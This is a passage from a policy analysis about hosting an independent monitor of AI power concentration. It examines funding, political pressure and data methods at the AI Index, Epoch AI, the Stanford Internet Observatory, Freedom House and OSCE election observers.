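The first AI Index report came out in 2017. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now hosts the index and published the ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, in April 2026. Kim and colleagues suggested placing their power index there.

An 18-member steering committee leads the AI Index. Four members have ties to companies that develop AI: Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, James Manyika works at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles works at Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham works at the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. They know the industry well, and the other 14 members could outvote them. But members can influence a report without a vote, for example by never proposing a measure that might embarrass their companies. Nothing public suggests that this has happened. A monitor at Stanford would still need its own board, with no one from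 a company it measures.

The institute relies on gifts and invites unrestricted ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. A monitor would want this kind of core funding, but its source matters. Unofficial notes in Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* list the supporters of the 2026 edition as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and the technology companies Quid and Infosys. If the list is right, the Index takes money from a US government agency and from two of the companies a monitor would watch most closely.

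### What the Index measures

Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced two. OpenAI released 20, Google 14 and Alibaba 11. The HHI calculated from these models is roughly 900 by organisation, which is half the American threshold for high concentration, and at least 4,100 by country, as the UN panel's figures showed.

Neither number reflects how many people use a model. Epoch AI's staff choose the "notable" models by hand, looking for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so a model that a company keeps secret is unlikely to appear. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its database, which changes the totals for past years. This is another reason for a monitor to keep earlier versions of its data available.

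The hardware figures are closer to what a monitor needs. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which implies an HHI of at least 3,600. Nvidia's share of chip sales is higher, at 83 percent, probably because Google and Amazon design chips that they install in their own data centres and rent out. Those chips add to capacity but hardly appear in sales.

The Index also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Stanford HAI warns that this count ignores their size. The Index has no figures on who owns them, so the count is of little use for measuring control.

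### Companies are disclosing less

For several of the largest recent models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the amount of training data or how long training took. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton track such changes in a separate project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses and award a point for each yes.

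*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. But 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. The Census Bureau's new question on AI use creates the same problem.

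Other evidence suggests that disclosure did fall. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its main model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still had the third-highest score. Fewer companies also prepared reports on themselves when the researchers contacted them, 7 of 23 in 2025 compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, so the transparency scores leave out two of the companies that matter most for concentration.

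| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Share of points for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% |
| Google | 41 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% |

IBM and Writer, an American developer of AI for businesses, disclosed the most about computing power, but both built small models. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues find that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. A monitor that relied on voluntary disclosure would therefore have better data on companies with little power than on the most powerful ones.

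Some of the questions would suit a monitor very well. They cover a developer's five largest government contracts, the five biggest businesses using its model, how it divides computing power among its teams, and whether selected outsiders get special access. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give such access along with approximate numbers of users.

The researchers let each company respond to its draft score, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Many of these changes were probably fair, since companies could point to documents the researchers had missed. A monitor should give companies the same chance and publish a log of every change.

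The project took a year, which is slow for a review of models chosen in May 2025. Software might speed it up. The researchers had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports, and it usually found information they had missed. But it also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove. The agent used Anthropic's Claude, so one of the companies under study supplied the tool, as with Cen and colleagues' map.

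### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Observatory opened in 2019 under Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. Its work on elections and vaccines got it into political trouble. During the 2020 presidential election, it and the University of Washington led the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. The companies labelled, restricted or removed about a third of the posts and pages reported to them. The Observatory's Virality Project later tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

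The researchers regarded this as a public service, and the companies made the final decisions. Critics argued that government officials were using universities to suppress lawful speech. In 2023 a House subcommittee under Jim Jordan, a Republican, began to investigate, and America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued over the Virality Project. By June 2024 two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford Marks a Dangerous Partisan Victory*. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere also faced online harassment and spent much of their time answering demands for documents instead of doing research (Michigan Public (2024)).

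Stamos left in November 2023. The following June, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that research director Renée DiResta's contract had not been renewed. Others on the eight-person team had to look for new jobs, and the Observatory would stop researching elections.

Stanford denied that it had closed the Observatory because of outside pressure. Stanford FSI's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* said that the founding grants were almost exhausted and that work would continue under Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. Jordan took credit for the closure anyway, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*. Both accounts could be partly right, because the pressure also made it harder to replace the grants. A foundation may hesitate to fund a project if doing so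 could lead a congressional committee to obtain the foundation's emails.

The legal threat weakened just after the Observatory had lost most of its staff. On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit against the federal government, *Murthy v. Missouri*, ruling six to three that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' contacts with social media companies were likely to harm them. The ruling did not end the cases against the researchers.

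Much of the less controversial work survived. Stanford kept the Observatory's child safety research, its journal and its annual conference. Few politicians would oppose the child safety research, which had recently found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train AI image generators. DiResta moved to Georgetown University. The University of Washington continued to study election rumours during the 2024 campaign, but the partnership did not return.

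A monitor could avoid some of the Observatory's difficulties by only publishing its findings and never asking a company to remove anything. Opponents would then have no grounds to accuse it of censorship, though they could still subpoena it. It should also give its researchers long contracts, because most of the Observatory's staff could not stay when the grants ran out. Hancock could stay because he was a professor.

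### Pressure through research grants

Since 2025 the federal government has shown that it can put pressure on an entire university. In March of that year it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, mainly over the school's handling of antisemitism on campus. Columbia agreed in July to pay $221 million in a settlement that restored most of the funding. In April 2025 the NSF also began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and other subjects it no longer considered priorities.

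Harvard refused the federal government's demands about hiring, admissions and the political views on its campus, and the government froze $2.2 billion in research funding. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the freeze was unlawful, and the government appealed. Stanford cut $140 million from its budget and laid off 363 people that summer, citing changes in federal policy.

None of these disputes concerned a measure of AI power, but the same method would work against one. Suppose a monitor costs $2 million a year and its university receives $1 billion in federal research money. A threat to 1 percent of that money would put $10 million at risk, enough to run the monitor for five years. The university's president would have to explain to cancer researchers why their laboratories might lose funding over a report they had no part in. Private funding would not protect the monitor, because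 the government would be threatening other researchers' grants. Even before any official made a formal threat, the president might ask the monitor to delay a finding.

Harvard's victory shows that courts can protect a university, but Harvard has the country's largest endowment and had the money to wait for a ruling. A safer arrangement would be a separate non-profit that rents offices at a university and appoints some of the university's professors. The non-profit would own its data and employ its own staff, so it could leave within weeks if the university came under pressure. V-Dem is less exposed to such pressure because its university is in Sweden and gets most of its money there.

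### How Epoch AI estimates computing power

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, has no university behind it and no power to demand data. It estimates the computing power that went into a model in several ways, depending on what the developer has disclosed. If the developer publishes the size of the model and the amount of training data, a simple formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to learn from it. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Meta's figure.

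If N or D is secret, Epoch AI can estimate the computing power used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that the developer probably used. If that information is also missing, it compares the model's test results with those of models whose computing power it knows. This is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have found a more efficient way to train. The estimates are likely to become less reliable as companies disclose less.

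For the world's total computing capacity, Epoch AI starts with the chips. It uses companies' revenue, their financial reports and analysts' estimates to work out how many of each type they have supplied. The AI Index uses these numbers to estimate how much electricity AI data centres can draw:

- The chips in use at the end of 2025 had a combined power rating of about 11.8 gigawatts.
- Cooling, networking and other equipment need power as well, so the total is about 2.5 times as high.
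- 11.8 × 2.5 gives about 29.5 gigawatts. The published figure is 29.6, because the Index uses unrounded numbers.

Anyone can check whether these figures are consistent. The AI Index puts total capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. Dividing 11.8 gigawatts by that number gives about 690 watts per H100 equivalent, very close to Nvidia's 700-watt rating for an H100. This does not confirm the number of chips, since both figures rest on the same supply estimates. The multiplier of 2.5 is a larger source of doubt. A multiplier of 2 would lower the total to about 24 gigawatts, and a multiplier of 3 would raise it to about 35.

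Epoch AI also uses satellite images and building permits to study individual data centres. The size of the cooling equipment visible on a roof indicates how much power a site can use. If a site could draw 250 megawatts, the same multiplier would leave 100 megawatts for chips, enough for about 143,000 H100s.

A satellite image cannot show who controls those chips. At a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle supplies the computing power and OpenAI uses it. Researchers have to establish each role from permits, company announcements and press reports. A monitor should record the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the main user separately, because any of the three could matter in a dispute.

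Estimates of chip ownership are probably least certain for Google, because it uses many chips of its own design and no sales figures cover them. If Google had 4 million H100 equivalents instead of the estimated 5 million, the combined share of Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be about 54 percent instead of 57. If it had 6 million, their share would be about 59 percent. The estimates are therefore precise enough to show that the three companies own more than half of the total, but not to detect a rise of two percentage points in a year.

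### The FrontierMath dispute

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been a major funder of Epoch AI. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, and one such contract damaged its reputation.

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems were unpublished, which was meant to stop developers from training their models on the answers. At first the best models solved less than 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*).

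OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write them, and most believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A contractor complained publicly in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune (2025)). He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

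Nothing public shows that OpenAI broke that promise. But readers had to trust a result reported by a company that had paid for the test, had seen most of the answers and was using the score to promote its model. Epoch AI had also accepted a contract that barred it from telling its own contributors who was paying. A monitor should refuse any such clause, even if the funder has good reasons for privacy.

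In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish that information. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch AI's later descriptions of the benchmark state OpenAI's role and how much of the material OpenAI can access.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. The result was not exactly comparable with OpenAI's earlier test, which used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems. Still, Epoch AI published a figure that embarrassed a paying customer, and OpenAI continued to work with it. This is better evidence of independence than the promise, though it concerns a test score and not OpenAI's power.

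### Which data would survive

| | AI Index | Internet Observatory | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Gifts, reportedly including some from AI companies | Founding grants, almost exhausted by 2024 | Philanthropy and paid work |
| Main opponents | None of note | Republicans in Congress and conservative legal groups | Contributors and readers, over one contract |
| Who pays for lawyers | Stanford | Stanford | Epoch AI |
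| What others can reuse | Public data, but no altered versions of the report | Published studies | Public datasets |

Stanford paid for the Observatory's legal defence but did not keep its staff. Epoch AI would have to pay for its own lawyers if it faced a demand like the one the FTC planned for METR. It could raise a legal defence fund in advance, which would also reassure its sources. The AI Index has faced the least conflict of the three, perhaps because it has not yet published a figure that a president or chief executive wanted to suppress.

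The Observatory's studies remain available, but nobody can observe a past election as it happened. Data on AI chips are easier to reconstruct, since companies' accounts and satellite images do not disappear after a few weeks. Anyone may reuse Epoch AI's datasets with credit, so another group could continue them if Epoch AI closed. Stanford's licence for the AI Index report allows copying but forbids distributing altered versions, so a successor could not simply publish an updated edition. A monitor should choose a licence like Epoch AI's from the start.

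Epoch AI's closure would also affect other organisations. The UN panel's count of American and Chinese models matches the AI Index's count, which came from Epoch AI. A mistake in Epoch AI's database would appear in all three, so citing them together would not independently confirm the figure.

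## Freedom House and the US aid cuts of 2025

Freedom House is an American non-profit, founded in 1941, that rates political freedom around the world. Unlike Stanford or Epoch AI, it already studies how governments use technology to control people, which makes it a natural candidate to host a monitor. But the US government historically provided most of its money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Internet freedom declines in US, Germany* (2025). President Trump froze foreign aid on January 20, 2025. Freedom House lost more than 80 percent of its programmes and laid off much of its staff.

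No public evidence suggests that the freeze was a response to a Freedom House report. In March 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced the cancellation of 83 percent of the programmes at USAID, then the main US aid agency, so Freedom House's losses were roughly in line with those of other aid recipients. A monitor therefore has to prepare for budget cuts unrelated to its findings as well as for retaliation.

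### What Freedom House could offer

Freedom House's yearly *Freedom on the Net* report scores each country out of 100 based on 21 questions. Some of the events it records are close to what a monitor of AI power concentration would look for. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of the latest edition, describes how Kyrgyzstan's president gave a state-run company a monopoly on international internet traffic in July 2025. In February 2026, Russia passed a law that lets its security service shut down the internet if the president issues a decree. Market shares would show the Kyrgyz monopoly but not the Russian president's new power.

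Freedom House also knows how to work with people who take risks by talking to it. More than 95 outside researchers contributed to the 2024 edition, which covered 72 countries, and the researchers for 25 of those countries chose to remain anonymous. A monitor would need similar contacts to count the police forces that use AI to track people.

The findings also seem to reach people who can act on them. Freedom House says technology companies have cited *Freedom on the Net* when refusing to sell products to authoritarian governments. It gave no examples and made the claim while appealing for donations, but few candidate hosts can claim such influence on the companies a monitor would watch.

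### What stopped, and what continued

Trump's order froze spending while officials reviewed foreign aid, and the government then cancelled most of Freedom House's grants. The organisation had been running programmes in more than 140 countries, and many of these programmes gave emergency help to journalists and activists. The cuts affected some of its research products more than others.

| Product | Loss of money | Effect |
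|---|---|---|
| *Nations in Transit*, on democracy in formerly communist countries | All its funding | Production stopped |
| China Dissent Monitor | Its US funding | Offline until June 11, 2025 |
| *Freedom on the Net* | A grant worth half its yearly budget | Shorter country reports in 2025, fewer countries in 2026 |
| *Freedom in the World* | No direct loss, as it took no government money | Fewer staff and less general funding |

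The freeze interrupted *Nations in Transit*, which had appeared since 1995. Freedom House also lost a new programme on transnational repression, in which governments threaten or attack their citizens abroad. The State Department had approved the programme in October 2024 and cancelled it less than four months later. Freedom House continued to collect data on such attacks, but could no longer pay partners on five continents to help prevent them.

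The China Dissent Monitor, launched in 2022, records protests in China and how the authorities respond. Individual donors paid for its return after months offline. In an earlier version of its account of the freeze, Freedom House (2025) wrote that the monitor had enough money for only 60 days. In a later version, it asks for help to keep the monitor running into 2026 and beyond. Censors can quickly delete posts and videos of protests, so some events from the months offline may be impossible to recover.

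In February 2025 Reuters journalist Laurie Chen reported that dozens of groups monitoring dissent, labour and human rights in China had suspended work and laid off staff. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told her that many had thought competition between the United States and China would protect them. A monitor that published embarrassing figures about Chinese AI could also wrongly assume that this work would protect its American funding.

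### *Freedom on the Net* after the money stopped

The State Department ended its grant to *Freedom on the Net* on March 4, 2025, which was 43 days after Trump's order. The next edition appeared that November and still covered 72 countries. Coverage fell only in 2026, when Freedom House covered 38 countries and paused the other 34.

| Edition | Countries | Published detail | Outside contributors named or counted |
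|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72 | Full country reports | More than 95 researchers |
| 2025 | 72 | Summaries of developments | About 20 experts and organisations, plus anonymous experts from four countries |
| 2026 | 38 | Abridged country reports | No comparable total |

The delay was partly due to timing, since the 2025 edition covered June 2024 to May 2025 and about nine months of that period had passed when the grant ended. Six former employees had also contributed before they left, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025 Acknowledgements* (2025). Five of the six were among the ten staff contributors listed in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Acknowledgements* (2024).

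Country coverage was therefore a poor early warning, since the project looked intact by that measure in November 2025. According to Vesteinsson in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025), Freedom House had ended its long-standing contracts with researchers and redesigned the project, and was still working out how to produce the report each year after the cuts.

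In the 2026 edition, Freedom House gives no reason for the pause. It says it chose the 38 countries to represent different regions, political systems and forms of internet control, and it asks readers for donations. The cuts are the most likely explanation, especially given what Vesteinsson said a year earlier. A monitor that drops a country should give the reason next to the missing score, because the country's government might otherwise claim that the monitor had cleared it.

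Dropping almost half the countries also makes comparisons harder. Scores fell in 27 of 72 countries (38 percent) in 2025 and in 16 of 38 (42 percent) in 2026. Declines may have become more common, or Freedom House may just have kept more of the countries where conditions were getting worse. Iceland had the freest internet in the 2025 edition and Estonia in the 2026 one, but that alone does not show that Iceland's internet became less free.

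Rankings have the same defect, because a country can rise several places when better performers are no longer ranked. Capital FM's *Kenya ranks fourth in Africa for internet freedom, scores 56 globally* (2026) reported that Kenya came fourth among just eight African countries and 17th worldwide.

Budget cuts can also distort an average by changing which countries it includes. If four countries score 90, 70, 40 and 20, their average is 55. If the monitor can no longer afford to cover the country that scored 90, the average falls to about 43, although conditions have not changed anywhere. A monitor should choose a small group of countries and companies to cover in every edition, and calculate its main trend from that group alone. It could add or drop others as funding allows.

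### Why separate budgets were not enough

*Freedom in the World*, which Freedom House has published since 1973, rates political rights and civil liberties. No government grant funded the report, but Freedom House moved some general funds away from it to cover costs left by the cancelled programmes. Freedom House also laid off people who had split their time between the report and government-funded projects, and warned that many country reports in the 2025 edition would be shorter.

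The overlap in staff is still large. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Acknowledgements* (2026) names eight people on the research and editorial team, seven of whom also worked on or advised *Freedom on the Net* 2025. *Freedom in the World 2024 Acknowledgements* (2024) lists ten people, five of them editors, and three junior fellows. The 2026 team has two editors. Some of these changes may have causes other than the aid cuts, but a team this small can hardly lose a grant for one report without affecting the other.

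Losing a government grant can threaten a privately funded report, even if the two projects have separate accounts, because they may share staff. Suppose an analyst costs $100,000 a year and spends half the time on the report and half on the government project. If the grant ends, private funding still covers $50,000 of the analyst's salary. The organization then has to find another $50,000, persuade the analyst to work part-time, or lose someone who may be the only person on the staff who reads Burmese.

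The diversion of general funds is more awkward, because core funding is normally the safer kind. At Freedom House, its flexibility also let managers take it from a healthy project to deal with an emergency elsewhere. Their choice was understandable, since people in danger had suddenly lost help, and a responsible manager might divert a monitor's funds for the same reason.

A monitor inside a larger organisation would therefore need money that its own director could spend freely but the host could not use for anything else. Its essential staff should work only for the monitor, under contracts it can pay for without the host. This would cost more than sharing editors and accountants, but less than rebuilding a team after every emergency elsewhere in the organisation.

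*Freedom in the World* kept its full geographical coverage, with 195 countries and 13 territories in the 2026 edition (Global Democracy Coalition, *Freedom in the World Report 2026*, 2026). Private funding protected *Freedom in the World* far better than it could protect *Freedom on the Net*, which relied on the State Department for half its budget.

### Measuring dependence on funders

The HHI, which sums squared percentage shares, can measure the concentration of a monitor's funding as well as that of a market. If one funder provides 50 percent of the budget and ten others provide 5 percent each, the HHI is 2,500 + 250 = 2,750. If eleven funders pay equal amounts, each provides about 9 percent and the HHI is about 909. Although both monitors have eleven funders, losing the largest would cost the first monitor half its budget and the second an eleventh.

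*Freedom on the Net* was close to the first case. It named seven donors in 2024, including the State Department. If the other six split the remaining half equally, the HHI was about 2,900. Freedom House as a whole depended more on the US government, whose grants supplied about 86 percent of its revenue in 2016. That share alone gives an HHI of almost 7,400, which is higher than the HHI implied by Nvidia's share of AI chip sales.

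A list of donors without amounts would have hidden the loss, because *Freedom on the Net* named seven donors in 2025, the same number as before. The State Department and the telephone company Verizon had left the list, and Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, and the Internet Society Foundation had joined it.

The HHI can also mislead. If the funder with 50 percent leaves and the ten others pay the same as before, each now provides 10 percent of a budget half the size. The HHI falls from 2,750 to 1,000, which looks like an improvement, though the monitor may have to dismiss half its staff. A monitor should publish its total budget and its largest funder's share alongside the HHI.

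It also has to decide which funders to count as one. Suppose five US agencies each provide 10 percent of a budget and ten private donors each provide 5 percent. If each agency counts as a separate funder, the HHI is 750. But Trump's order applied to foreign aid across the government, so a single decision could have stopped all five grants. If the agencies count as one funder, the HHI is 2,750 again.

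Governments can also cut aid at the same time without coordinating. In February 2025 Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. The Netherlands, whose foreign ministry supports *Freedom on the Net*, also planned large cuts. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) includes a survey of affected organisations and examines other governments' cuts alongside the American ones. Replacing one large American grant with five European ones would lower the HHI, but all five could still shrink in the same year.

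If a monitor has many funders, each may want a separate application, financial report and meeting, and a staff of eight could spend much of its time on them. The monitor might do better with a common agreement in which all funders accept the same yearly report and promise a year's notice before ending their support.

### Google, Meta and editorial independence

Google and Meta are among the donors to *Freedom in the World* 2026, and Google also supported *Freedom on the Net* 2025. Both companies already supported *Freedom in the World* before the freeze, so their support did not begin as a replacement for government funding. Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) also lists Google among the donors to *Freedom on the Net*. But a donor that keeps giving the same amount provides a larger share of a smaller budget, and twice the share if the budget halves.

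Some of the new money came from the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, which in September 2025 promised *Freedom in the World* $500,000 over two years (Freedom House's *Charles F. Kettering Foundation Pledges Multiyear Support for Freedom in the World*, 2025). Freedom House has also begun a campaign to raise $85 million for its 85th anniversary (Freedom House's *Expanding and Defending Freedom Around the World*), which would take 170 gifts the size of Kettering's. An AI company could provide the whole sum without much difficulty, so refusing money from AI companies will always mean giving up a lot of potential funding.

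Freedom House states in its 2025 acknowledgements that "Our donors have no influence over the content of our publications." In an earlier booklet, which names Amazon, Google and Verizon as donors, Baker, Barak and colleagues wrote that donors also do not influence the organisation's research priorities. The difference may be only a matter of wording, but a monitor should promise both, because a company could benefit more from keeping a measure out of the report than from softening a sentence about it.

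Google's support creates a limited conflict of interest at Freedom House, which mainly studies how governments treat people, because governments also regulate Google. In 2025 *Freedom on the Net* recommended keeping "safe harbor" rules, which protect internet services from liability for much of what their users post. Google, which owns YouTube, benefits from such rules. Many defenders of free speech support them for other reasons, and nothing suggests that Google influenced the recommendation, but readers have to trust Freedom House on this.

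Google would be one of the main subjects of a monitor of AI power concentration. Staff would have to decide whether to count chips that Google uses for its search engine, how to treat its stake in Anthropic, and whether to describe a rise of two percentage points as important. Reasonable people could disagree about each decision, so a donor could benefit without anyone falsifying a number. A researcher worried about next year's salary could always choose the option that favors the donor and defend it honestly.

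Freedom House has a stricter rule for the United States, where it is based, and pays for all US-related research in *Freedom on the Net* with domestic private donations. This prevents the US government from paying for its own assessment and makes it harder to dismiss criticism as the work of a foreign government. The 2025 edition lowered the US score by three points, and the 2026 edition left it at 73 out of 100. But the rule as stated does not exclude donations from American technology companies.

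A monitor would need to do more than copy the rule by using non-Google money for its research on Google. Market shares add up to 100%, so a change to Google's share also changes those of Microsoft, Amazon and everyone else, and a donation from one company would affect the credibility of the whole table. The ban on money from AI companies and their owners would therefore have to cover all the monitor's work, including its work on surveillance and lobbying, and extend to foundations with large stakes in those companies.

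### Three other American-funded monitors

Besides Freedom House, the US aid cuts of 2025 affected the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which predicts food crises; the Demographic and Health Surveys, which measure health in poorer countries; and the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that detect and evade internet censorship. Different people restored each of these three.

| Programme | What stopped in 2025 | How work resumed |
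|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | Public website and forecasts, from late January | The US government restarted it; the website returned about five months later |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | The US-funded programme, cancelled in February | The Gates Foundation paid for part of the work |
| Open Technology Fund | Its main federal grant, cancelled in March | The fund sued, and the government withdrew the cancellation within weeks |

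The Open Technology Fund lost its grant in a separate decision about US international broadcasting. It was better protected than most aid contractors because Congress had named it in law and set aside money for it. The fund sued and kept its grant, but it had to keep fighting in court to receive the payments. A legal right to funding would help a monitor only if it could pay its staff and lawyers while waiting for the money.

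The fund's troubles could also affect other monitors. It has supported the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which collects measurements of blocked websites and which Freedom House thanks for help with the 2024 edition of *Freedom on the Net*. The State Department therefore paid for half of one monitor while another part of the US government helped fund one of that monitor's data sources. Freedom House's list of donors would not show the funding for the data source.

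The Demographic and Health Surveys had run since 1984 and supplied many governments with their best figures on births, child deaths and nutrition. Interviewers ask mothers about children born over many years, so a later survey can recover some of the missing information. The Gates Foundation was a suitable rescuer for health research, but it would be a more problematic one for a monitor of AI power concentration because Bill Gates made his fortune at Microsoft.

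FEWS NET also faced direct pressure over a finding. In December 2024, under President Biden and a month before the freeze, it warned that famine was likely in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel objected that it had used an outdated estimate of how many people remained there. FEWS NET withdrew the warning, and US officials confirmed to the Associated Press that they had asked it to.

The ambassador may have had a valid point about the population, since estimates varied widely. But readers could not easily judge the dispute once the warning had been removed. The US government funded FEWS NET, asked it to withdraw a finding, closed it and later restarted it. A monitor's funding agreements should therefore let funders publish an objection beside a finding, but never let them have the finding removed.

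## Election observers and regional legal bodies

Election observers judge sitting governments, often the day after a vote. The best-known observers in Europe work for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include the United States, Russia and all of the European Union. Its election office is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), in Warsaw. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, judges laws rather than elections. Both bodies examine whether a ruler's power has limits. But ODIHR can observe an election only if it is invited, and the United States did not invite it in November 2026.

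### How ODIHR observes an election

In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, the member states promised to invite one another's observers to their national elections. The promise is political, so no court can enforce it, and each government still has to send an invitation before each election.

A small needs assessment team then visits the country to decide what kind of mission it needs. For the American midterm elections of November 8, 2022, the team came in late May, and ODIHR (2022) published the team's report on June 29. The mission had 17 experts in Washington and 40 long-term observers around the country. About 110 members of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, who sit in their own national parliaments, joined them for the vote, according to the Assembly's *More than 100 OSCE parliamentarians to deploy to the U.S* (2022).

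A typical full mission has about 12 core experts, several dozen long-term observers and several hundred short-term observers, according to ODIHR. Long-term observers spend weeks following the campaign, the media and the handling of complaints. Short-term observers arrive for a few days around the vote and fill in the same forms at every polling station, so ODIHR can add up their answers. ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* describes each stage and includes sample forms, so a government knows in advance what the observers will ask, and critics can check whether they followed the forms.

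ODIHR normally gives its preliminary findings the day after the vote, but the full report takes much longer. Its final report on the American elections of November 2024 came out in April 2025.

The OSCE's budget needs the consent of all 57 members, so any one of them, including Russia or the United States, can block it. The members could not agree on a budget for 2022, and for years afterwards the OSCE operated on temporary instalments at the 2021 level while prices rose. In December 2025 the United States demanded a cut of at least €15 million by the end of 2026, according to ZDFheute's *Wahlen in den USA* (2026). That is about 11 percent of the 2021 budget. Election missions are partly protected because the governments that send most of the observers also pay for them.

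Appointing ODIHR's director also requires consensus. In July 2020 Tajikistan and Turkey objected to extending the director's term, and the office had no permanent head until December. A monitor of AI power concentration at ODIHR could lose its director the same way, even if no member disputed its findings.

### The American midterms of November 2026

OSCE observers had attended 12 rounds of American federal elections since 2002, including the 2018 midterms during President Trump's first term. On September 23, 2026, the OSCE announced that it had not been invited to observe the November 3 vote. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) notes that this was the first time this had happened since the OSCE began observing American elections. No later invitation appears to have followed, so ODIHR did not observe the election.

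IVN's *No Watchdogs Allowed* (2026) reports that by August, ODIHR's public calendar still showed no needs assessment visit for the midterms, although it should already have taken place.

The administration gave two different explanations. A State Department spokesperson said the OSCE should use its limited resources where it could have the greatest impact (Attack of the Fanboy, *Why Won't International Observers Monitor the 2026 U.S. Midterm Elections?*, 2026, relaying MS NOW). A White House spokesperson said Americans themselves should observe American elections (UA.News, *For the first time in 20 years, the U.S. has declined*, 2026, citing The Hill). The State Department's reason might not apply in another year, but the White House's would rule out foreign observers permanently.

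Fredy Gsteiger, a Swiss diplomatic correspondent, offers another explanation in Swissinfo's *What's behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026). He says American officials had spent months trying to persuade the OSCE to withdraw its report on the 2020 election, which found that the vote was properly conducted. The administration has not confirmed his account.

Even an invitation from the federal government gives observers only partial access, because each state decides whether they may enter its polling places. In *USA 2024 general elections*, ODIHR recommended changing federal and state law to guarantee access at every stage. A monitor that wanted to visit American police forces would face the same difficulty, since states and cities run most of them.

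### Armenia's election of 2003

There is good evidence that observers can change what officials do. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) examines Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which supporters of the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, committed widespread fraud. If observers deterred fraud, Kocharian should have done worse at the polling stations they visited.

Observers often choose polling stations that look suspicious or are close to their hotel, which makes comparing observed and unobserved stations useless. In Armenia, OSCE staff instead gave each team a fixed list of stations. They designed the lists to cover the whole country without sending two teams to the same place, and they had no data on how each area was likely to vote, so the assignment was close to random. Armenia's election commission also published the results for every polling station.

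In the first round, on February 19, Kocharian averaged 54.2 percent at stations without observers and 48.3 percent at stations with them, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. In the second round, on March 5, the difference was about 2 points. His second-round share was still about 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round. Officials there may have expected the observers to return. This would also help explain the smaller gap in the second round, because the comparison group included some stations that observers had visited two weeks earlier.

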